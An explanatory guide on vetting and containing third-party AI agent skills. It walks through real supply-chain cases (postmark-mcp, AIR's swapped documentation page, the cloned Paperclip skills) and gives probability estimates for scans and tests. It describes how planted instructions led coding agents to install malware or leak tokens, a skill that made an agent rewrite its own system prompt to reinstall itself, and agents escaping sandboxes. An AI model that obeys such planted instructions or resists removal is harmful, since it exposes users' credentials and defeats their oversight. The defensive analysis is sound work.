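| The agent happened to ignore a malicious instruction | Yes, if it sometimes obeys | Testing with the user's own model |
| The request didn't involve the harmful part | No | Trying every function the skill advertises |
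| The date hadn't arrived | No | Moving the sandbox's clock forward |
| The attacker's server was holding back | No | Restricting which servers the skill can contact in daily use |
| The skill recognised the sandbox | No | Comparing runs in two different environments |

At SkillDetonate's pace, an hour allows 23 runs. If all 23 tested the same request and came back clean, the plausible accident rate for that request would be at most about 12%. For a stranger's skill, it would be better to spread the runs over all the advertised functions, several dates, and machines with and without a fake wallet. The bound for each situation would be much looser, but the test might find attacks that 23 identical runs could never reveal.

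## Re-checking a skill after it changes

A test covers only the version the tester ran, along with the web pages and servers that version relied on that day. Scans, reviews and skill cards have the same limit. Any of them can go out of date when the agent installs an update or someone edits a web page the skill uses.

*Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) reconstructed the histories of 3,159 skills in 856 code repositories and found that most revisions changed a rule or a procedure. An update therefore usually changes what the agent does, so a clean test of the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

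### What each kind of evidence can reveal

The publisher may release a new version, a page or service that the skill uses may change, or the account or repository may pass to a new owner.

| Change | Would a signature reveal it? | Would a pin? | Would a past test? | Would a reputation score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New release from the same publisher | No, because the same key signs it | Yes | No | No, because the score carries over |
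| Altered web page or remote service | No | No | No | No |
| New owner of the account or repository | Yes, if the new owner lacks the old key | Yes, if the new owner changes the files | No | Usually not, because the listing often keeps its record |

An altered web page is the hardest change to detect because the skill's own files, hash and signature stay the same. A reputation score falls only after someone discovers the harm. A past test can't reveal any of these changes, but its record is still useful for comparison when someone retests the skill.

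### One added line in postmark-mcp

The tool server postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. According to Koi, a developer in Paris copied the code from Postmark's official repository and published it on npm under the same name. He used his real name, and his GitHub profile was full of legitimate projects. The first 15 versions worked as promised.

Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp added one line of code that blind-copied every email to an address at what appears to be another of the developer's side projects. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*.

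A signature would not have helped, since the same person published every version. Pinning version 1.0.15 would have kept the new line out. A fresh test could also have caught it, but only if the tester read the contents of the requests and checked the recipients. A list of contacted servers would have looked normal, because the server presumably still sent its requests to Postmark, which then delivered the extra copies.

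Nobody knows how much email the developer collected. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, guessed that about 300 organisations were affected, assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads, so the weekly rate can't have stayed at 1,500 for long. Few of those downloads may have come from real users, because automated downloads like those of Tenable's test package could account for the whole total over 16 releases.

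### AIR's landing-page skill

In June 2026, the security company AIR showed that a skill could turn harmful without any change to its files. AIR's skill, brand-landingpage, offered to interview users about their brand and build them a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. AIR said the preparation took less than an hour.

The Hacker News reports that AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub repository that held 156 skills and had around 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and it appeared under the repository's star count. AIR didn't need to buy fake stars, because the skill was shown with real ones that people had given for other work. AIR then ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

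Every scanner that AIR tried marked the skill safe, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones on skills.sh. They examined the skill's folder, but the instructions that mattered were on a website. The skill had the agent install Stitch's software kit by following the documentation at a web address that contained "Stitch" but belonged to AIR. At first the address led to Google's genuine documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

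Johannes Hoppe later examined the traces on GitHub and reports in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (2026) that the SKILL.md file was still public in September and contained no malicious line. Its first phase told the agent to treat the documentation as "the ground truth", install the kit if it was missing, and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author might write the same instructions for a new tool that changes often. The only thing wrong was an address in a short list of links at the end of the file.

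Before AIR changed anything, a user could have caught this by looking up where Google hosts Stitch and comparing the two addresses. A test at that stage would have found nothing wrong because the agent would have read the genuine documentation. After the swap, the signature and pin would still have matched.

AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents. Hoppe's check supports AIR's description of the method but can't confirm that number, which comes from AIR alone. The Hacker News notes that AIR was launching a skill marketplace and promoted it at the end of the same report. AIR's claim about the scanners is easier to believe because Trail of Bits had bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh three weeks earlier, using a different method.

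### The cloned Paperclip skills

Real attackers used a similar delay a few weeks later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign against users of Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with its own skills.

On 2 July, GitHub user karli-paperclip copied the whole Paperclip repository into an organisation with a similar name. By 5 July, skills.sh listed the copied skills, whose files were still identical to the originals. On 11 July, the attacker added the same setup guide in seven places, with instructions for agents to download a program from a misspelt Paperclip domain, run it and delete it. The program searched more than 100 locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent what it found to the attacker.

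The main skill files still described ordinary work. They directed the agent to the setup guide only when Paperclip needed installing or starting, and some did so through another skill. So an agent tested on a machine where Paperclip was already running might never have opened the guide.

By 2 August, the skills had more than 1.7 million installs on skills.sh. That figure adds up the installs for several skills, so someone who installed the whole set is counted several times. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many victims there were.

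The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* attributes the campaign's success to patience, because the skills gathered installs while they were clean. They did, but for only six days. On 11 July, the skill site's 24-hour trending list showed 46,600 installs across six of the skills. Six days at that pace would give about 280,000, so most of the 1.7 million must have come after the attacker added the guide. Pinning the version would have protected people who installed in the first week, but everyone else received the malicious version from the start and needed someone to check it.

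The same attacker published two packages on PyPI, the Python registry. Researchers reported one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills stayed up for three weeks. Vercel and GitHub removed everything within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report, so the delay was in noticing the attack. In a press release that month, Zenity (2026) described another malicious skill that went undetected for several months and passed 250,000 installs. Zenity sells agent security and was launching a free testing service, but the quick removals support its account of the Paperclip skills.

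### Names that change hands

An attacker can also take over a name that people already trust. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, explain how this can happen on skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, whose install tools fetch skills from GitHub. When a GitHub user renames an account, GitHub redirects the old links. But someone else can then register the old account name and create a repository with the same name as the original, and the old links will lead there instead. GitHub prevents this only for repositories that had reached a certain number of downloads.

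The researchers found 121 listed skills that depended on seven repositories open to such a takeover. Most were obscure, with a median of 25 downloads among those on skills.sh, though one had 2,032. There are probably more, because the researchers checked only repositories with at least five stars. They registered the abandoned account names themselves so that attackers couldn't.

A pin works well here because the agent either installs the version the user approved or installs nothing. ClawHub hosts the files itself, which avoids the problem of abandoned GitHub names.

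Pins give less protection when the abandoned name belongs to something the skill downloads. The 925 skills that AIR reported taking over had this weakness. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, they took dependencies or prompts from dead links, which AIR registered. Sequoia is an investor in AIR, so this isn't independent confirmation. If the link is in the skill's text, taking it over leaves the skill's files unchanged, so the user would need a pin or signature on the material behind the link.

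### A routine for changes

*Agent Skill Security* (2026) proposes that a repository of skills treat every update as a new submission. It would check the source, integrity, version history, dependencies, meaning and permissions again before the update replaced the old version. An individual can follow the same principle with less work:

1. Make a list of installed skills, with the publisher, the approved hash, the outside addresses each skill uses and the date of the last check. Many people will first have to find out what they have installed.
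2. Pin each skill and turn off automatic updates. Keep the agent itself up to date, because flaws such as Plugin4Shell can make pins useless.
3. When a new version appears, compare it with the approved one. For a skill stored in git, the command `git diff` followed by the two commit hashes shows every changed line. Look for new addresses, commands, hooks, dependencies and permissions.
4. Retest the skill if the change affects what the agent does. Give the old and new versions the same tasks in the same sandbox, several times each, and compare the files they open, the servers they contact and the data they send.
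5. Refuse skills that take instructions from a web page, or save a copy of the page and have the skill use that.
6. Allow the skill to contact only the servers it needs, and look into any attempt to reach another.
7. Check regularly whether the publisher or marketplace has withdrawn a skill, and remove it if so.

Comparing versions is probably the best use of a user's time. In postmark-mcp, the comparison would have shown a new line that added a recipient to every email, and in the Paperclip skills, seven new copies of a guide containing a download command. Comparing SKILL.md alone would not have been enough in either case, so the comparison has to cover every file.

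Re-checking a typical skill isn't much work. *Agent Skill Evolution* found a median of two revision commits (saved sets of changes) between the first and last versions it observed. A large update is harder to review, and a bad line is easier to miss in it. Users who don't understand the changes can stay on the old version or ask someone who does to review them.

Copying a web page into the skill's folder lets a pin cover it. If a user of AIR's skill had saved the genuine Stitch documentation and changed the link to point to the copy, the later swap would not have affected them. Editing the folder invalidates the publisher's signature, so the user should verify the signature before editing and record a new hash afterwards. The copy will also become outdated. Any packages the agent installs by following the documentation need their own pins, because the copy doesn't freeze them.

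A live service can't be copied in this way, and comparing local files won't show a change to a tool server on someone else's machine. The user can only limit the data and permissions the service gets and repeat the tests from time to time.

A network rule that allowed only Paperclip's real servers would have blocked the download from the misspelt domain. A similar rule would not have stopped an agent from reading AIR's altered page if the user had approved that address along with the skill. It would probably have missed postmark-mcp as well, since the stolen email went through a server that the tool needed.

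### What pinning costs

Pinning a skill to one version blocks fixes as well as malicious updates. If an author fixes a flaw like the one in the business-travel skill, which let an email run a hidden command, people who pinned the old version remain exposed until they update.

Evidence from copied skills suggests that many people never re-check a skill after it changes. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) traced about 2.2 million cases in which a GitHub repository acquired a skill. Only 20.9% of the copies received a later edit of the original. Seddik cites research in which 47% to 84% of ordinary copied code files received security fixes. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the one for skills covers edits in general, and people have less reason to adopt a change of wording than a security fix. Still, an author who repairs a skill can't expect the repair to reach most copies.

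Seddik recommends that platforms distribute versioned references, which record where a skill came from and which version the user has. The user can then stay on one version but still learn that a newer one exists. A folder copied by hand doesn't include its source or version unless the user writes them down.

Some people compromise by waiting a fixed time before they install each update. How long they need to wait depends on how quickly someone notices a bad release:

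| Malicious release | Time until someone reported it |
|---|---|
| paperclip-ai on PyPI | Under an hour |
| browser-use-headless on PyPI | Under two hours |
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 on npm | 8 days |
| Paperclip skills on skills.sh | About 3 weeks |

A two-week wait would have avoided the first three but not the Paperclip skills, and it would leave users with known flaws for two weeks after each fix.

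A better rule is to delay ordinary updates but promptly review any release that fixes a flaw the user is exposed to. Such releases may be fairly rare, since Li and colleagues found that an agent's input could seldom reach the known library flaws in ClawHub skills. The user should still compare the files before installing an urgent fix, because an attacker can call a malicious release a security update.

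### Removing a withdrawn skill

When a marketplace withdraws a skill, copies usually remain on users' machines. The developer of postmark-mcp deleted it from npm after Koi contacted him, but installed copies could still forward email. Zenity Labs warns that copies of the Paperclip instructions may also survive in other repositories and on users' machines.

A missing listing or repository is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove malice. Holzbauer and colleagues found 21,800 skills that marketplaces still listed even though their files were no longer in the repositories. They attribute this to owners reorganising their repositories.

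Deleting a malicious skill's folder may not be enough to stop it. Zenity found a skill that told the agent to edit its own system prompt, the standing instructions it reads in every session, so that the agent would reinstall the skill if the user deleted it. *MalSkillBench* describes another skill, project-init, that made every later session download and run the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. After removing a malicious skill, the user should therefore check the agent's standing instructions, memory, hooks and other skills for changes made since it was installed.

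Zenity Labs advises treating both the agent and the machine as compromised if the malicious code ran. Users who can't rule that out should replace every credential the skill could have reached. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) recommends uninstalling postmark-mcp, replacing any credentials ever sent through it and searching the email logs for blind copies. Using a different machine to replace credentials is safest, because malware still running on the first one could steal the new credentials too.

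## Combining the evidence into a decision

Whether to install a skill depends on how likely it is to be malicious, given all the evidence, and how much damage it could do with the access it would get. Clean results lower the likelihood, though often by less than they seem to. Limiting access reduces the potential damage, even from a malicious skill that has passed every check.

### The five kinds of evidence side by side

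| Evidence | What it is evidence of | How it fails | What defeating it costs | Is the failure visible? | Can trust be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | The key holder approved exactly these files | Stolen key, wrongly issued certificate, skipped check, or a malicious key holder | Nothing for a malicious publisher; a theft or deception for an impostor | At once if someone alters a file; late if someone steals the key | Yes, by revoking the certificate, if the agent checks for revocation |
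| Builder attestation | What the author says the skill does, or how a service built it | False description, or a true record of a harmful build | Almost nothing for a description; a break-in for build provenance | Sometimes, if the files contradict the description | Partly; the builder can correct a statement, but old copies keep it |
| Community signal | Other people used the skill, and the publisher has a record | Fake accounts, an inherited record, or users who don't notice a theft | About $10 for 100 stars; months of work for a detailed history | Rarely, until a victim complains | Slowly, through reports; install counts may never fall |
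| Scan verdict | The scanner found too little in the files to object | Disguised code, harmful content stored elsewhere, or a finding rated too mild | A round or two of rewriting against a public scanner | No | Partly; the marketplace can change the verdict, but installed copies remain |
| Behavioural test | What the skill did in those runs | A condition that wasn't met, an agent that ignored the instruction, or a later change | A date check and some patience | No | Partly; a retest can overturn the result, if someone runs one |

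Signatures fail differently from the other four. An altered file fails the signature check immediately, and the authority can revoke the certificate if the key is stolen. A scan or test that misses an attack gives the same clean result as it would for a harmless skill, so nobody can identify the error until a victim or researcher discovers the harm.

Users can therefore treat a failed signature check as a reason to stop, and the other results as evidence of how likely the skill or plugin is to be safe. A valid signature or a matching pin is very weak evidence of safety when the user doesn't know the publisher, but it can show that the installed files are the ones that somebody scanned and tested.

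### What a clean test does to the odds

Bayes' rule combines a test result with the base rate, which is the share of skills that are malicious before anyone tests them. For a clean result, the rule is:

P(malicious | clean) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate.

The lowest base rate in the marketplace studies was 0.16%. SkillDetonate, the sandbox test from Ji and colleagues, had a detection rate of 87.3% on real malicious skills and a false-positive rate of 2%. With these rates, a site with a million skills would get the following results:

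| Test result | Malicious skills | Harmless skills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,397 | 19,968 | 21,365 |
| Clean | 203 | 978,432 | 978,635 |
| Total | 1,600 | 998,400 | 1,000,000 |

About 1 in 4,800 skills with a clean result would be malicious, compared with 1 in 625 before the test. Only about 6.5% of the flagged skills would be malicious, because harmless skills are so common that even a 2% error rate produces far more false alarms than real detections. On a site like this, a flag is a reason to look at the evidence behind it. If the evidence shows that the skill sent a canary credential out of the sandbox to an unknown server, the chance that it is malicious is much higher than 6.5%.

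At the 11.9% base rate that Koi found on ClawHub in early February 2026, about 86% of flagged skills would be malicious, and a skill that tested clean would have a 1.7% chance of being malicious. That chance is more than 80 times higher than in the first example, so a user needs to know where a skill came from before interpreting its test result.

These figures are illustrative because their inputs come from different studies of different skills. The 2% false-alarm rate is especially uncertain because it rests on three false alarms in a small synthetic sample. Even if the skills in that sample were unrelated, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 5.7%. At the lower base rate, that range would put the malicious share of flagged skills from about 25% down to 2%. The figure for clean skills would stay between 1 in 4,600 and 1 in 4,900.

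The calculation also covers only malicious skills. A carelessly written skill from an honest author can pass the same test and still have a vulnerability that someone else can exploit.

### An attacker who has planned for the test

The 87.3% detection rate is an average over known malware, much of it crude. If an attacker's skill behaved exactly like a harmless one until a date next year, the test would flag it only as often as it flags harmless skills, so d and f would both be 2%. The terms (1 − d) and (1 − f) would then cancel, and the formula would reduce to the base rate. If all malicious skills were like this, a clean result would leave the risk unchanged at 0.16% or 11.9%.

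In reality, some attackers plan for the test and others don't. The table shows the chance that a skill with a clean result is malicious, depending on how many malicious skills can hide in this way:

| Share of malicious skills that can hide from the test | Base rate 0.16% | Base rate 11.9% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 4,800 | 1.7% |
| 10% | 1 in 2,900 | 2.8% |
| 50% | 1 in 1,100 | 7.1% |
| All | 1 in 625 | 11.9% |

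Nobody knows what share of malicious skills contain hidden attacks. Even if it were 10%, those skills would make up nearly half of the malicious skills that pass, because the test removes most of the others.

### Why clean results can't simply be multiplied

A user can multiply the miss rates of a scan, a test and early reviews only if their misses are unrelated. In that case, if each check misses 20% of malicious skills, all three together miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

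Different checks often miss the same malicious skills, because one trick can defeat several checks. Suppose that 10% of malicious skills keep their harmful part on an outside server and switch it on later, so all three checks miss them. If each check misses 20% of malicious skills overall and their other misses are independent, the three together miss about 10.1%. That is nearly 13 times the 0.8% expected if all their misses were independent.

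AIR's landing-page skill linked to a web page that changed only after people had installed the skill. Hoppe describes this as exploiting the gap between review and use. None of the three checks made before the change could have detected it, and a fourth check at that stage would not have helped.

A more recent campaign defeated a different set of checks. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* reports that on 26 November 2026 AIR counted 487 public repositories containing the TrojanPony malware. Many were copies of well-known skills with a word such as "improved" added to the name. The copies mostly did what users expected, so an early reviewer could honestly have praised them.

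On Windows, a TrojanPony skill started a genuine, digitally signed update program for the text editor Notepad++. Windows also loaded an altered library file that the attackers had put next to the program, and this library installed a password stealer. A signature check on the update program would have passed. Three automated security services had given one of the infected skills a "PASS", and it was still listed in a public directory during the investigation. A Linux sandbox could not have run the Windows program. Twenty of the repositories belonged to a legitimate developer whose access token the attackers had stolen, so the developer's good record would have been misleading too.

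The low agreement between scanners that Koc and colleagues measured mostly reflects which harmless or doubtful skills each scanner flags, since so few skills had a malicious verdict. Multiplication is safe only if the scanners' misses are unrelated among malicious skills, which the study doesn't show. Koc and colleagues also warn that the final verdict and one of the scanners both rely on language models, which may share mistakes.

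Some signals also depend on each other, so what looks like two pieces of evidence is really one. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a guide from a non-profit that publishes security advice, describes attackers who release a skill on a lightly checked marketplace and then use its install count to promote it on a stricter one. It also reports that attackers used Skill Defender, a scanner that was itself a ClawHub skill, to make their own skills look trustworthy.

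A second check adds the most when it would fail for a different reason than the first. After a clean sandbox test, another sandbox test adds little, but looking up who owns each web address in the skill could expose a planned swap. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping scanners as a cheap first filter but not basing trust on them. Koc and colleagues consider sandbox testing the most accurate signal, but too expensive to be the only one used across a whole marketplace.

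### What a wrong decision would cost

The chance of malice is only half of the decision. A rough rule is to install a skill only if its benefit is greater than the expected loss:

expected loss = P(malicious) × damage

Suppose that a malicious skill with full access could cost the user $50,000, and that one confined to a container with a single unimportant folder could cost $500. These amounts are invented, but the comparison is useful:

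| Situation after a clean test | Chance of malice | Expected loss with full access | Expected loss with limited access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate 0.16% | 1 in 4,800 | $10 | $0.10 |
| Base rate 11.9% | 1.7% | $860 | $9 |
| Base rate 11.9%, and every attacker can hide | 11.9% | $5,950 | $60 |

A skill that saves $100 of work would be worth installing with limited access in all three situations, but with full access only in the first. A clean test result divides the odds of malice by about eight if attackers haven't planned for the test, and leaves them unchanged if they have. Limiting access divides the damage by 100 in both cases, and also limits the harm a careless skill can do.

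The rule leaves out harm to other people. Someone who handles customers' data or an employer's servers should also count the customers' or employer's losses, which usually makes full access much harder to justify.

### A text-only skill from a known company

Suppose a well-known software company publishes a signed skill for writing release notes. It contains two pages of instructions and no scripts.

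A skill without scripts can still be harmful. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes tests with AGENTS.md, a text file of instructions that coding agents read automatically. The security company Forever planted a file that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but included an instruction to install a malicious package. Codex followed it in more than 90% of attempts, though most attempts used a harmless stand-in for the package. The long, dull text helped, because Codex refused a short request to install the package. Forever also wrote a version with instructions for Claude Code to send its traffic, including the user's login token, through an attacker's server, and Claude Code complied about half the time.

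Most of the risk here comes from someone impersonating the company or breaking into its systems. Checking the signature against the company's own key rules out most impostors but not an intruder who can use its signing system, so the user should also read the two pages. OWASP warns that attackers can hide instructions in characters that an agent reads but a person can't see, so it helps to open the file in an editor that shows these characters.

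If the signature is valid, and the text contains nothing odd and doesn't send the agent to a web page for further instructions, installing and pinning the skill is reasonable even with ordinary access. A sandbox test would add little, because all the instructions are there to read.

Even the signature matters less when the agent's access is limited. Writing release notes only requires reading one project and producing one document, so the user can turn off the agent's shell and web access for the task and let it write only to an output folder. A malicious version of the skill could still produce misleading notes, but it would have no obvious way to steal a key. With these limits, an unsigned copy from a stranger might be acceptable.

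### A popular anonymous skill that wants credentials

Suppose a skill with 200,000 installs backs up files to a cloud storage account. Nobody knows who publishes it, and it asks for the account's access key.

Requiring a key is weak evidence that a skill is malicious, because many harmless skills need one. In the ClawHub data from Koc and colleagues, SkillSpector flagged possible data theft in 2.9% of the skills with a clean verdict and 3.9% of those with a suspicious one. If those verdicts are roughly right, such a flag raises the odds that a skill deserves suspicion by only about a third.

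The key matters more when estimating the possible harm, because a malicious skill could use it to copy or delete everything in the account. The install count doesn't offset that risk, since the cloned Paperclip skills had 1.7 million installs, and OWASP says five of ClawHub's seven most downloaded skills were malware at the height of the ClawHavoc campaign. An anonymous publisher also has no outside reputation to lose.

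The user should not install the backup skill with their main key, even after a clean scan and test. In the earlier example, a 1.7% chance that the skill was malicious gave an expected loss of $860. A backup skill is likely to be worth far less than that, because the storage company probably offers its own tool.

Limiting the skill's access can change the answer from no to a cautious yes. Many cloud services let users create a second key that opens only one folder, can't delete anything and expires after a month. The user can also run the skill in a container that holds only the files to be backed up and can connect only to the storage service. At most, a thief would get copies of those files. That may be acceptable for holiday photographs but not for payroll records, because the skill has to read whatever it backs up. If the service offers only a key with full access, the answer is still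 no.

The network rule offers limited protection because a malicious skill could upload the files to the attacker's account at the same storage company, much as postmark-mcp sent stolen email through the service its users had approved. The limit on which files the skill can read therefore matters more.

### A new skill with no reputation and a clean test

In the third case, somebody uploaded a skill last week that turns lecture notes into flashcards. It has no stars, reviews or known publisher, but the user ran it in a sandbox and found nothing wrong.

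The lack of stars or comments is close to neutral evidence, since most ClawHub listings have none. But it also means other users are unlikely to have noticed any problem, so the decision depends on the base rate and the test. The test deserves more weight because the user, not the publisher, chose the tasks.

Testing a new release can be useful even though it has no history. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* summarises a study in which Ox Security examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. It reports that 82% of MCP servers, presumably of those Ox had flagged, were malicious in the first version Ox observed. If skills are similar, many attacks are already in the files when a user first tests them, but the user then has no clean earlier version to compare them with.

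Among the skills Ox flagged, 44% contained instructions to send data out and none ran code during installation. A test that only installs the flashcard skill would therefore miss the most common kind of problem.

A clean test isn't enough to trust a skill that has full access. On a marketplace like ClawHub in early February 2026, the remaining risk that the skill is malicious would be 1.7%, or about 7% if half of the attackers had planned for a test. Few people would accept either risk for a flashcard maker that could read their saved passwords.

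The user can install the skill if its access is limited. It needs only a copy of the lecture notes and somewhere to save the cards, not the internet. If it is malicious, the user might lose a copy of the notes or get some wrong flashcards. Limiting access makes the test almost unnecessary, although it is still a good way to find out whether the skill works.

The user shouldn't widen the skill's access later just because it has behaved well for a month, since a patient attacker's skill would do the same. A better reason is a new task that needs the extra access, and by then the user may have better evidence about the publisher.

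### Containment as an alternative to trust

In all three cases, limiting access changed the answer more than another clean result would have. The security company CertiK argues more generally in *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary* that marketplaces will always miss some dangerous skills, so the agent's software should be built to contain the ones that get through. It points out that Apple doesn't rely on app review alone either.

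CertiK supported the argument with an experiment on ClawHub in March 2026. It uploaded a web-search skill whose code was ordinary except for a deliberate flaw that let a remote server choose which program the skill loaded. OpenClaw's review rated the skill suspicious, but VirusTotal's result was still pending, and the skill installed without a meaningful warning. When the researchers asked OpenClaw to use it, the skill ran their command on the host computer and opened the calculator.

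ClawHub has since changed its review process, so that gap may have closed. A more lasting limitation is that the review tested for coherence. ClawHub told its reviewing model, "You are not a malware classifier. You are an incoherence detector," and explained that "benign" doesn't mean safe. A flawed skill can easily pass this check if its code fits its description.

CertiK wants agents to run third-party skills in isolation by default. It also wants each skill to declare the files, connections and tools it needs, and the agent's software to enforce those limits while the skill runs. CertiK offers its own skill scanner, so it isn't making this argument simply to sell an alternative to scanning.

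The main reply to CertiK is that useful skills often need the access that makes them dangerous. An email assistant has to read private messages and send new ones, and a skill that deploys software needs the keys to a live server. Confining either tightly enough to prevent all harm would also stop it from working. OWASP describes a database skill that holds an administrator's password. A hidden instruction could make it wipe the data, and a container around the skill wouldn't prevent this, because the skill has to be able to change the database to do its job.

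This reply is right about the access a skill needs, but many skills get much more. An email assistant doesn't need the user's SSH keys, and a database skill that writes reports needs only read permission. Containment can remove the unnecessary access, leaving the user to judge whether the evidence justifies the rest. Some necessary access can be narrowed too. An assistant that saves drafts for the user to send is almost as useful as one that sends them itself, and it can't quietly forward a mailbox by email.

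Containment can also fail in practice. CertiK concedes that people turn off a sandbox if it keeps asking for confirmation or breaks common skills, and its *OpenClaw Security Report* lists disabled sandboxes among the common configuration mistakes. The report also found sandboxing gaps in several parts of OpenClaw, because each part had its own checks instead of sharing one set.

If there is a 5% chance that the container fails in one of these ways, the average damage from a malicious skill in the earlier example rises from $500 to about $3,000. At a 1.7% chance of malice, the expected loss rises from $9 to about $51. That is still far below the $860 expected loss with full access, so an imperfect container is well worth using, but it isn't a reason to install skills that already look suspicious.

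### What OWASP and government agencies advise

Current official advice also puts more weight on limiting access than on any single check. OWASP says no single control is enough and recommends combining signatures, provenance, narrow permissions, sandboxes, scans and organisational oversight. Its proposed skill format would list the exact files a skill may read and web domains it may contact, and would block changes to the agent's standing instructions and memory unless the user allowed them.

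OWASP's advice to reject unsigned skills is hard for marketplaces and users to follow today because it would rule out nearly everything on ClawHub. OWASP's sample sandbox code runs a skill's shell script without an agent or a network connection. This is a safe way to run an unknown script, but as a test it would miss malicious instructions and anything the script tried to download.

Government guidance is more restrictive about what agents should do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, says organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. For third-party tools, it recommends a regularly checked list of approved versions, which fits well with pinning and re-testing. It also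 recommends taking components only from trusted sources, so an organisation still needs a way to decide which publishers to trust.

The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends stricter isolation. According to DIGIT, it advises always running agents in a sandbox and doing the riskiest work on a disconnected system, with all the necessary tools downloaded beforehand. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that the agency wants network connections blocked by default where possible. The NCSC also warns against relying only on a model's built-in safeguards, and says an agent might find a weakness in its sandbox and escape.

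This advice would allow the release-notes skill and the flashcard maker to run in a sandbox, once someone had checked and approved a specific version. The backup skill would be much harder to approve. An organisation that followed the joint guidance wouldn't let an agent handle payroll records at all, so the skill's 200,000 installs and clean test wouldn't affect its decision.
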